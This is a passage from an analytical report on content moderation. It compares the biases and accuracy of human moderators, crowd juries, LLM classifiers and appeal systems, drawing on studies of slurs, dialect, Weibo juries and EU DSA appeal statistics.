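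Findings about particular groups don't always carry over to another task. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) examined about 136,000 judgements by crowd workers. It paired characteristics of raters with characteristics of the people a post was about. Raters with a given characteristic differed significantly from other raters in 900 of 1,950 pairings, though most differences were mild. Young adults tended to flag less hate than older people, whereas in the toxicity study people under 35 flagged more. Gay raters tended to flag more than others and lesbian raters less, a difference that a single "LGBTQ+" category would hide.

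A platform might therefore send posts to reviewers from the community concerned. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tried something similar with 21 people, who each judged posts containing a slur that some members of their own community have reclaimed. There were 100 posts for each of three slurs. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for a homophobic slur and 0.21 for the "b-word". The raters were few and untrained, but the result suggests that reviewers from the same community may notice things an outsider would miss and still disagree with each other.

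None of these studies tested contract moderators, and direct evidence on how well they judge unfamiliar languages and cultures is scarce. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) notes that platforms often outsource moderation to people outside the Global North, some of whom earn as little as $1.80 an hour. A moderator with 15 seconds per post and little knowledge of the culture would presumably struggle to judge reclaimed slurs.

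### Dialect, identity terms and slurs

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the long history of unequal errors in automated moderation. In 2019, Maarten Sap and others showed that models trained on popular hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were written in African American English. Two years later, Dias Oliva and colleagues found that a widely used toxicity tool rated many American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts.

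Commercial tools still had related problems in 2025. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five of them, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. The tools often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged content related to Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, but missed hate speech that avoided slurs, especially when aimed at LGBTQIA+ people.

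The tools also wrongly flagged counter-speech, which challenges hate speech and often repeats it. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), this was the category where three language models performed worst. One example is a post that quotes "I hate gay people" to call anyone who says it a bigot. These were weak models, but the leading LLMs that Gligoric and collaborators tested made similar mistakes.

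In November 2026, Chance and Chang's *Policy Over Purpose* tested nine systems on the 300 posts with reclaimable slurs. The systems agreed poorly with the raters' majority vote, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation tool beat that, when the researchers added definitions to the prompt. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, so it would be a poor choice for social media posts.

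The systems did worst on the n-word, and Chance and Chang see this as an unequal burden on Black users. However, the systems did better on slurs where the human raters agreed more, and agreement was lowest for the n-word and highest for the b-word. A majority vote is unreliable when the raters barely agree, so some of the systems' apparent errors may come from the labels. The raters were also told to suppose that the author belonged to the group, while tools such as WildGuard received only the text. Neither point justifies a system flagging 100% of reclaimed uses. But the test can't show how much worse the systems are than a human moderator, and it used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

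### Whether models lean towards removal

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the hate speech dataset where no model had passed Omar and colleagues' replacement test. The raters in that dataset had answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. A statistical model separates the rater's lean from the content of the comment:

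log(odds of the more hateful answer) = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's threshold − step between the two answers

A rater with a high threshold chooses the more hateful answer only for worse comments. All nine LLMs in the main comparison had lower thresholds than the median human, so they were more inclined to flag comments. More capable models tended to have higher thresholds (a correlation of 0.52 across 33 models), so the strongest models of December 2026 may be closer to people.

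The direction of the bias also depended on the question. The LLMs applied the broad label "hate speech" more readily than their other answers predicted, but they tended to be stricter about what counted as dehumanisation, violence or genocide. A platform could therefore make the same model more or less lenient by changing the question.

Sachdeva and Boudol then checked whether each model's threshold changed depending on the group that a comment targeted, and found significant changes in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. All nine LLMs flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. These expectations were based on human ratings, so the result for Muslims could mean that the LLMs were too strict or that the human raters were too tolerant of attacks on Muslims.

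### Language coverage

Meta's earlier AI systems covered about 80 languages. The company says its newer systems, which have 98% coverage, can also understand slang, emoji and "niche subcultures", but it gives no accuracy figures by language. To illustrate their grasp of nuance, it describes how they detected a fake sporting goods shop from its use of the real company's logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Detecting such a scam is useful, but it doesn't show whether the systems understand jokes in a language such as Tamil.

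In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, an independent study by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), trained native speakers used Twitter's own hate speech policy to label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from a single day in 2022. No automated system combined high precision with high recall in any of the languages, and performance was particularly poor in the non-European ones. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate speech only by flagging large numbers of harmless tweets.

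Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful on average, so even a good model would have trouble with precision. If a model caught 80% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest, about four in five flagged tweets would still be harmless. But rarity alone would not explain the gap between languages. The eight languages, including Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, are all widely spoken. The languages Meta has recently added probably have fewer speakers and less training data, so its models might perform even worse on them.

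The study did not test Meta's systems, which may be better than GPT-5.1, especially if Meta trained them on its reviewers' decisions in each language. But a system can cover a language without judging its content well. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes an earlier classifier, built for Singapore's mixture of languages, that could outperform LLM-based tools on local text. CyberWell, which campaigns against online antisemitism, gives an example of what local knowledge can involve. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* describes an Instagram video that celebrated the Holocaust and referred to Jews with a juice box emoji. The code works because "juice" sounds like "Jews" in English, so a literal translation would lose it.

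Human review is uneven across languages too. Tonneau and colleagues simulated what Twitter's reported number of moderators could achieve if software ranked tweets for them. In the simulation, English, French and German users saw meaningfully less hate, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". If a language has hardly any reviewers, content that isn't judged by a model, even a mediocre one, may not be reviewed at all.

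### How human bias enters a model

The choice of examples can introduce bias before anyone labels a post. Hartmann and colleagues mention a well-known dataset in which one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A classifier could do well on such data by learning one person's style. If a word such as "gay" appears mostly in abusive examples, a classifier may also learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse.

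Labels reflect raters' own views, and training can amplify them. Suppose 60% of raters find a harmless dialect phrase offensive. If five randomly chosen raters vote on each post that contains it and the majority decides, about 68% of those posts will get the label "toxic". A classifier that learns to predict the likelier label may flag every post containing the phrase, even though 40% of raters don't find it offensive.

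Sap and colleagues tested whether scores from Google's Perspective reflect some raters' views more than others'. On anti-Black posts, its scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with everyone else's. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the evidence is only suggestive.

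Researchers can also add bias when they combine datasets. Machlovi and colleagues trained a model called SafePhi on their collection of ten datasets, and it scored a macro-F1 of 0.89, well above OpenAI's moderation tool. One dataset contains 36,050 Reddit comments with slurs, and the researchers classed 98% of them as unsafe, including non-derogatory uses and words that only share a spelling with a slur. A model can therefore raise its score on this collection by learning to flag the words regardless of their meaning.

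LLMs also learn from human preferences. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts people would prefer, then use it to shape the LLM's behaviour. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models were about 4% less accurate on average at predicting people's preferences for texts in African American English, and often scored these texts lower than equivalents in mainstream English. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the dialect also makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because quality and toxicity filters remove it disproportionately. These problems make moderation errors more likely, though the results don't measure such errors.

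### What platforms can correct

A model's general tendency to remove too many or too few posts is the easiest bias to fix, since a platform can change the score at which the model removes a post. Errors that affect some groups more than others are harder to fix. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the average probability it gave of a violation also fell for derogatory uses (by 0.06, against 0.13 for reclaimed ones), so it would probably miss more real abuse. Definitions also helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 worse. A clearer policy may therefore not help a platform's model, so the platform should test each change on posts by and about the groups concerned.

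A more varied pool of raters can stop one group's views from dominating the labels, but the raters will still disagree. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, setting Perspective's threshold separately for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, compared with 86% from setting it for each individual. Much of the disagreement was evidently within groups. Individual thresholds would suit a filter that users control, but they don't help a platform decide whether to remove a post for everyone.

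Simulating varied raters is cheaper than recruiting them, but it has not worked well. Giorgi and colleagues told an LLM to answer as each of the raters in their dataset, giving it details such as the person's age, religion and politics. The simulated groups differed significantly in only 65 of the 1,950 pairings, compared with 900 for the real groups. The main model and the three others they tried were all small, so stronger models might do better.

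### Whether people and models correct each other

Defenders of human review often argue that people will correct a model's bias. The model in the first table wrongly removes 20 posts in standard English and 80 in African American English. If a person reviews everything it removed and restores three-quarters of the wrongly removed posts in each group, 5 and 20 wrongful removals remain, and the gap shrinks from 60 posts to 15.

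But if the reviewer shares the model's bias, they might restore three-quarters of the posts in standard English and only a quarter of those in African American English, leaving 5 and 60 posts wrongly removed, respectively. Total wrongful removals fall from 100 to 65, so the reviewer has added value by the usual measure. Yet acceptable posts in African American English are now 12 times as likely to stay down as those in standard English, up from four times before the review.

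The argument that a model removes human bias is only partly right. A model does remove differences between reviewers, so the decision on a post no longer depends on whether a conservative or a liberal sees it. But if most of the people who labelled its training data shared a bias, the model keeps that bias and applies it to every post. A platform can, however, find and correct such a bias more easily in one model than in thousands of moderators.

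Both arguments depend on how often people and models are biased in the same direction, and there is little evidence on that. In the 36 pairings where Giorgi and colleagues found bias in both real raters and the LLM imitating them, the two biases were essentially unrelated in strength and direction (a correlation of −0.105). This is mildly encouraging for human review, but it concerns a small model playing a role, not the default judgement of a model that a platform would use. The nine LLMs that Sachdeva and Boudol tested all leaned further towards flagging than the median person, so human reviewers might well restore some of what such models remove. But when the LLMs' ratings alone set the scale, they ranked comments by hatefulness in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.92), so people and models could still share many mistakes about particular groups.

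None of these studies had trained moderators and a current model judge the same posts from different groups, then counted the errors both made. A platform could do this with its own records if it calculated the share of wrongful removals that its reviewers corrected for each group. A total across all groups would have made the biased reviewer in the example above look like an improvement.

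## Users and crowds as reviewers

Professional moderators mostly decide alone, whereas crowd reviewers pool their judgements, usually by majority vote. Each crowd reviewer may know the rules less well than a professional, but the group can make fewer mistakes than any one of its members would. Whether it does depends on how often each person is right and how much their mistakes overlap.

### When several judgements beat one

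Suppose five people vote on whether a post breaks a rule, and each has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others. The probability that at least three are right is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five people are right. Pooling judgments improves accuracy when people are right more than half the time and reduces it when they are right less than half the time. A larger crowd strengthens both effects.

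| Each person is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 76% | 94% |
| 45% | 41% | 31% |

Raters who are right 65% of the time overall may be right only 45% of the time on some kinds of post, such as jokes in a dialect that few of them know. On those posts, adding more raters makes the crowd's decisions worse.

The calculation also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which they don't if they share a misunderstanding. Suppose that all the raters misread the same 30% of posts, and that each is right on about 93% of the rest. Each is still right 65% of the time, but a majority of five is right only 70% of the time, and a majority of a thousand would do no better.

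Organised voting does more damage. If two of the five panel members belong to a rival group and always vote for removal, an acceptable post stays up only if the other three all judge it correctly. If each of them is right 65% of the time, that happens 27% of the time. The panel would still catch 96% of real violations, so a platform that checked only for missed violations might think the panel was working very well.

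### Users, software and professionals on the same ten comments

In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared how users, paid moderators and an AI system judged real comments from AOL's website. OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers, surveyed 863 registered users, all unpaid volunteers, on whether to keep or remove each comment. Barnoy analysed their answers on ten comments, two each from the categories of violence, doxxing (exposing someone's private information), hate speech, sexual explicitness and personal attacks. Barnoy compared these 8,588 decisions with what OpenWeb's AI system and paid moderators had done with the same comments.

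| Comment | Users who would publish it | AI system | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxxing A | 91% | Publish | Publish |
| Personal attack A | 83% | Publish | Publish |
| Violence A | 82% | Publish | Publish |
| Doxxing B | 78% | Publish | Block |
| Sexually explicit A | 67% | Publish | Block |
| Hate speech A | 58% | Publish | Block |
| Personal attack B | 56% | Hold | Block |
| Violence B | 51% | Hold | Block |
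| Hate speech B | 50% | Hold | Publish |
| Sexually explicit B | 45% | Publish | Publish |

Users chose to publish in 66% of their decisions, while the AI leaned towards publishing 70% of the comments and the professionals published 50%. Users agreed with the AI 65% of the time (kappa 0.19) and with the professionals 54% of the time (kappa 0.09). The AI and the professionals agreed on six of the ten comments. Of the users, 523 agreed more often with the AI, 118 more often with the professionals, and the rest equally often with both.

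The users' judgments were close to the AI's mostly because both were lenient. A system that published everything would have agreed with users 66% of the time, slightly more often than OpenWeb's AI did.

A majority vote would have made the users look even more lenient. The full group of 863 would have published nine of the ten comments, including all five that the professionals blocked, though two of the nine votes were almost tied. It would have removed only one comment, which both the AI and the professionals allowed. If the professionals' decisions are taken as correct, individual users were right 54% of the time, but the majority was right on only four of the ten comments. The result could equally mean that the professionals were too strict for the people who use the site.

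The users' reasons help to explain the gap. In 38% of decisions to publish, the user said that the comment was not toxic. In another 35%, the user considered it "toxic but not enough to justify removal". In about 8%, the user appealed to free speech. So at least a third of the decisions to publish came from people who might have answered "yes" if asked whether the comment was toxic. Annotators answer roughly that question for many of the datasets used to train and test models, so their labels may overstate how much people want platforms to remove.

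Users who voted to remove a comment usually gave one of the five categories as their reason, but in only 61% of those cases did their choice match the category the study had assigned. Two users could agree to remove a comment but disagree about which rule it broke.

Ten comments are too few to support conclusions about whole categories, especially since the study's organisers picked them as typical examples. Users saw no thread, article or username, which may be why so few objected to doxxing, since a reader may need to know who somebody is to see that a comment exposes them. The survey, which OpenWeb designed and ran with some input from Barnoy, asked what the site should do with each comment, not whether the comment broke a particular rule. Only one professional judged each comment, and that person's colleagues might have disagreed.

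The AI could either "publish" a comment, which a moderator then checked, or "hold" it until a moderator approved it. Neither decision was final, so when a moderator blocked a comment that the AI had published, the process may have worked as intended. The study is therefore decent evidence that users and professionals disagree about which comments are acceptable, but weak evidence about whether AI judges borderline comments well.

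### Who sits in the crowd

A crowd's verdict depends on who is in it. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) reused answers from 16,221 people in the large US toxicity survey discussed earlier. The survey had also asked them whether they would remove each comment. Women, ethnic minorities and lesbian, gay and bisexual people were somewhat more likely to want the same comment removed. For example, the predicted rate of wanting removal was 33% for women and 30% for men.

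Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators, in which one member, chosen at random from those who had rated a comment, decided whether to remove it. They measured the percentage reduction in the toxicity each group perceived. When men's share of the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. LGB users saw as large a reduction as other users only when LGB people made up about 40% of the team.

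Majority voting raised that threshold to about 70%. If LGB people make up 10% of a pool, they decide 10% of posts when each post goes to one member, but they hold a majority on fewer than 1% of five-person panels. Pooling votes therefore removes minority views as well as the quirks of individual moderators.

These results call for some caution because the simulation of majority voting relied on estimates of how people would have judged comments they never saw. The measure also counts only the toxicity that a team removes, not wrongful removals, so a team that deleted everything would get a perfect score.

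### Juries on real platforms

Riot Games ran one of the largest user juries, the Tribunal, for its game League of Legends. From 2011, players could vote on whether to punish others for abuse or sabotaging matches. Reviewers saw chat logs, complaints and statistics from up to five matches, and about 100–150 voted on each case, according to *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015).

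Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, estimated from Riot's public statements that a vote cost about $0.02 in virtual currency and that the Tribunal reached a verdict every 126 seconds. The second figure is the rate for the whole system, so it doesn't show how long a case took. The Tribunal was slow because it considered a player only after hundreds of reports. A Riot employee said that the Tribunal's verdicts matched the decisions of Riot's own staff about 80% of the time and that the staff were less lenient. OpenWeb's professionals were also stricter than its users.

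Weibo, a Chinese social network, began letting users judge one another's posts in 2012. Under its rules, staff handled clear violations, user committees judged the rest, and the company had to obey their verdicts. Jurors voted independently within 24 hours and gave a reason. Few of the jury cases were borderline. Zhao and Hu (2025), in *Unveiling Strategic Governance and User Dynamics in Weibo's Community-driven Content Moderation System*, found that 84.5% of votes went to the complainant and that the margin was 20% of the votes or less in only 5.8% of jury cases.

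Zhao and Hu suspect that Weibo used juries to gain public backing for decisions that might anger people. About 38% of cases with more than three complainants went to a jury, compared with 2.3% of cases with one. That fits their explanation, though cases with more complainants could also have been more serious.

The jurors also put in less effort over time. The reason they gave most often for their votes was "Decide.", which appeared more than 1.2 million times, and during 2013 more and more of them entered only a blank space or a punctuation mark. Complainants won more often over the same period. This may be because jurors had stopped reading the cases carefully, but Weibo was also sending them a different mix of cases by then.

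Some Weibo users also coordinate their reports. *Let’s Report Our Rivals* (2023) describes celebrity fans who report critics' posts together, partly to keep their standing among other fans. In the records Zhao and Hu studied, 928 users had repeatedly reported the same targets as one another. The clusters they formed accounted for about 14,000 of some 11 million cases. These users coordinated complaints rather than verdicts. Weibo drew jurors at random, so a group would find it much harder to fill a particular jury than to flood a poll that anyone can join.

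Weibo suspended the juries in 2014 and revived them in 2021 with more control over the jurors. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan et al., 2022) and *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) report surveys on whether people see such juries as legitimate, which is a separate question from whether the juries judge well.

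### Letting the jurors talk

When jurors vote without discussion, the one juror who recognises a coded insult can be outvoted. In a discussion, that juror can explain the insult to the others, but discussion can also make people follow whoever speaks first.

*Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) tested whether the same jury would decide similar cases alike. The researchers changed the pseudonyms participants saw so that a group could meet again without realising it. The experiment had 1,403 participants, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. To the researchers' surprise, juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion hardened the majority's initial view. A jury that begins with a wrong majority may therefore reach a unanimous but wrong decision.

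Combining people's views without discussion made decisions less consistent in this experiment, but in the hate speech study by Abercrombie and colleagues, a majority vote was more consistent than the typical worker. The tasks differed, since the workers judged the same texts twice and the juries judged new cases that resembled the old ones. Neither experiment measured whether discussion makes decisions about harmful content more accurate.

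Discussion also takes a lot of labour. Six people who discuss a post for ten minutes use an hour of labour between them. A moderator who spends 15–20 seconds per item would review 180–240 items in an hour. Even on Reddit, where moderators are unpaid, *Venire* (2024) rejects panel review of every case as too much work for them. It proposes using a model to pick out the cases that need a panel.

### Community Notes and contested harm

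On X's Community Notes, users write notes that add context to a post, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Most research on the system concerns factual accuracy, but this rule matters for harmful content too. The rule stops one political side from outvoting the other, but it will tend to produce no note when the two sides disagree about whether a post is harmful.

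The notes are also a weak remedy when harm spreads quickly. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* reports that the think tank Demos found the notes failed to mitigate the harmful and inaccurate information behind the UK riots of summer 2024, partly because most users never saw the notes. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warned against relying on a similar system in some crises, conflicts and elections. Two studies, *Gaming Consensus* (2026) and *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), found that coordinated raters could manipulate the core algorithm, although X has since added a defence.

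### Whether a model can replace the crowd

If a model can predict how a crowd would vote, a platform may not need the crowd. Prediction is instant and takes little compute, and nobody has to read the abuse. A model can also represent the public better than a small panel does. When the public splits 60–40, a five-person panel often sides with the minority by chance, whereas a model that correctly predicted the split would always side with the majority. With jury learning, the platform can also choose the mix of people whose votes the model predicts.

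Real crowds can also be careless. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that, before screening, many paid workers neglected the task and marked every answer true or every answer false. The study pooled the votes of several LLMs on posts about US elections and reports results comparable to human annotation.

Blackburn and Kwak made an early version of this argument. They trained a model on the Tribunal's records and argued that it could replace the crowd with no real loss of accuracy. The model's ROC AUC for predicting verdicts was 0.80, and they compared this with the crowd's 80% agreement with Riot's staff. But ROC AUC and percentage agreement are different measures, and the model was predicting the crowd's verdicts rather than the staff's. Even a model that matched the crowd on 80% of cases might match the staff on only 60%, if it differed from the crowd only where the crowd agreed with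 the staff.

The model also did worse when the players' vote had been close, which is when a real vote is most informative. *LionGuard* (2024), a study of moderation in Singapore, has a similar gap. LLM and human labels matched more than 90% of the time on texts where the people were unanimous and so were the LLMs. The researchers left the contested texts for later work.

Some developers instead use models to imitate different kinds of people. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes a model that consults simulated members of the targeted community when its classification is uncertain. Such panels may be less varied than they look. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), which did not concern harmful content, LLMs played two experts using profiles based on their doctoral theses. The answers depended more on the LLM than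 on the expert it was playing. The two simulated experts disagreed on 110 items, and after debating them, they matched the real experts' consensus on only 22%.

A real crowd can also know about things that earlier votes don't reflect, such as a local scandal or a change in what people find acceptable. A model trained on last year's votes would miss these unless it got the information elsewhere. Its predictions could remain confident even as the crowd's opinion changed, and the platform would find out only by asking people again.

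For familiar kinds of post, a good prediction can probably replace most votes, particularly if the platform only wants to know how typical users would react. Real votes are more useful on new kinds of content, and on a random sample of posts to check that the predictions are still accurate. On some posts, though, neither votes nor predictions would settle what to do. Users split almost evenly over one of the hate speech comments on AOL, which the AI had held and a professional had published. Even a perfect prediction of their vote would have been about 50%, so OpenWeb would still have had to decide what to do with the comment.

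## What appeals reveal about mistakes

When a user appeals, somebody reviews the decision, and the platform records whether it changed. The share of appealed decisions that change is the reversal rate. In the EU, platforms have reversed tens of millions of decisions in two years. But appeals cover only the decisions that somebody challenged, and the published figures rarely show whether a person or a machine made the first decision, so these reversals are weak evidence that software makes mistakes on a huge scale and that people correct them.

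### Levels of appeal

A user normally appeals to the platform first. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users the right to do this for free and requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these appeals. YouTube says a person reviews every appeal. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision reviews appeals over removed videos.

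Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine certified bodies in eight countries. They are usually free for users, and the platforms pay. Their decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith. Some of the researchers work for one of these bodies, User Rights, so their support for the system is to be expected.

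Meta's users can also appeal to the Oversight Board once they have exhausted the company's own process. The Board chooses the cases it hears, and its decision on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. Settlement bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe mainly check whether a platform applied its own policies correctly. The Board also asks whether Meta's decision respected human rights, so it can reverse a decision that followed Meta's rules exactly. A reversal by the Board may therefore mean that the reviewer made a mistake or that the rule itself was wrong.

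### How often platforms change their own decisions

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The appeals covered account suspensions and reductions in a post's visibility as well as removals.

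Appeals data also include decisions that have little to do with harmful content. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* analysed the reports that the largest platforms filed for the second half of 2025. The platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints whose outcomes they disclosed, but the rate varied enormously.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed, fully or partly |
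|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Shopping services have the highest reversal rates, and a typical complaint there presumably concerns a product listing. Among the video services, TikTok reversed its decision in nearly five times as large a share of complaints as YouTube did. TikTok's first decisions may be worse, or its appeal reviewers may be more willing to overrule colleagues. YouTube may also receive more baseless complaints. It imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months, far more than any other large platform.

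None of these figures separates reversals of human decisions from reversals of automated ones. The DSA reports include accuracy figures for automated moderation, as Maynard notes elsewhere, but those don't show how often people make mistakes on similar posts.

Even splitting the figures by whether a person or software made the first decision could mislead. When a human reviewer at Meta decides that an image breaks the rules, the company may add it to a bank of forbidden images, and software then removes every copy. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* describes how a cartoon about police violence in Colombia was added to a bank by mistake. Each removal of a copy would count as an automated error in the statistics, although a person had made the only judgement. Meta has since added a system that looks for unusual spikes in such removals.

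### Settlement bodies and defaults

The most detailed figures from a settlement body are in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for the year to March 2026. The Centre made 10,285 decisions, which fall into three groups:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 |
| Found for the user by default | 7,378 |

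A default usually means that the platform didn't send the content to Appeals Centre Europe within 30 days. It shows that the platform failed to cooperate, but not that its decision was wrong. Platforms lost 88% of cases if defaults count as reversals, and 59% of the cases where the Centre saw the content. The Centre's previous *Transparency Report* (2025) led with the combined figure, which was then more than three-quarters.

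Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts. Users sent the Centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but it received enough material to judge fewer than 150 of them. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those, so an account holder who wins by default might well have lost if the platform had sent the material.

Defaults may also explain much of a jump in the EU-wide figures. Settlement bodies overturned 52% of closed cases in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission, and 85.5% of 7,770 cases in the second half, according to Maynard. The Centre opened to disputes about suspensions only in June 2025, and many defaults followed. At User Rights, platforms lost 84.4% of all concluded cases and 72.1% of those with a substantive review. Maynard offers two other possible explanations for the jump, that stronger cases reach this stage or that platforms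 are too generous to themselves on internal appeals.

#### Hate speech that platforms left up

Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,433 decisions by platforms to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech. It overturned 1,006 of them, or 70%.

| Platform | Decisions reviewed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 291 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 74% |
| Facebook | 385 | 61% |
| YouTube | 192 | 58% |

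The Centre overturned only 31% of decisions to leave up alleged misinformation and 45% of the 77 decisions to remove alleged hate speech, so it doesn't simply side with whoever complains. Platforms therefore seem to have missed a lot of real hate speech among these cases.

However, the cases are far from a random sample. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 decisions to leave content up that the Centre reviewed, and they presumably chose cases they expected to win. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its cases. Another organisation, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of racist Instagram comments posted around a Champions League match, many comparing Black players to monkeys. The Centre overturned Meta in all 20 it had reviewed by the time of the report. Such comparisons clearly break Meta's rules, so they aren't borderline.

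The 70% is also poor evidence about human or machine judgement, because some cases may have involved no judgement. Most of digiQ's disputes concerned Slovak posts that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. The platforms also seem unpersuaded by the Centre's decisions for the three campaigning groups. The Centre knows of only a handful of cases in which they acted on those decisions. In the rest, they rejected the decision or did not reply.

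### The Oversight Board's tiny sample

Users and Meta sent the Oversight Board 558,235 cases in 2024, a third more than the year before, according to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the latest with annual totals. The Board issued 65 decisions that year, about one for every 8,600 cases submitted. The report doesn't give the share of decisions that went against Meta, but that share would mean little anyway because the Board chooses difficult and important cases.

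Of the 65 decisions, 32 were standard decisions with a full review, two were expedited and 31 were summary decisions. The Board issues a summary decision when Meta reverses its own decision after the Board selects a case, so all 31 involved a mistake that Meta admitted. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* includes a 2026 example about an educational Instagram post on the anatomy of the vulva. Meta removed the post, then restored it with a warning screen after the Board asked about it.

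These cases help explain how mistakes happen, and some have led Meta to change its rules for everyone. But they can't show how often Meta is wrong, because there are only a few dozen of them and they were hand-picked.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts and 5% of the removals are wrong. People whose posts were within the rules are more likely to appeal, so suppose 20% of them do, compared with 2% of people who broke the rules. Assume also that the appeal reviewers never make a mistake.

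| | Removals | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct removals | 950,000 | 19,000 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 29,000 | 10,000 |

The platform reverses 10,000 of the 29,000 removals that users appeal, or about 34%, although only 5% of all its removals are wrong. It also leaves 40,000 wrong removals in place because nobody appeals them.

In general, if *e* is the share of removals that are wrong, *a* is the share of wrongly affected users who appeal and *b* is the share of rightly affected users who appeal, then flawless review gives

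reversal rate = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

The reversal rate equals the error rate only if rule-breakers and wrongly affected users are equally likely to appeal. It can also rise or fall without any change in the quality of decisions, and a company could report such a fall as an improvement. If the platform made its appeal button easier to find and 10% of rule-breakers started to use it, the reversal rate in the example would drop from 34% to under 10%. If wrongly affected users stopped trusting the process and only 5% of them appealed, it would drop to 12%.

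Appeal reviewers also make mistakes. If they restored 90% of the wrongly removed posts and 10% of the rightly removed ones, the reversal rate would be 38%, and about one in six restored posts would break the rules.

A platform can estimate its error rate much better by checking a random sample of removals than from appeals. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says the company does this on Facebook and Instagram, sometimes with two people labelling each item and a third settling disagreements. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026, as judged by Meta's own labellers.

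Maynard puts the reversal rates of the large social platforms, apart from YouTube and Snapchat, between 30% and 46%. If 9% of a platform's removals were wrong and flawless reviewers reversed 35% of appeals, users whose content was wrongly removed would have been about five times as likely to appeal as those whose content was rightly removed. That seems plausible, so a low error rate across all removals is compatible with a much higher reversal rate on appeal. Maynard therefore overstates how well the reversal rate measures error by calling it the nearest thing to a "self-graded error rate" under the DSA.

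Meta's sampled figure is also limited, because the company assesses its own decisions and averages the results across all types of content, from spam to satire. Meta doesn't publish separate figures for human and automated removals, so the sampling doesn't show which makes more mistakes.

### Who doesn't appeal

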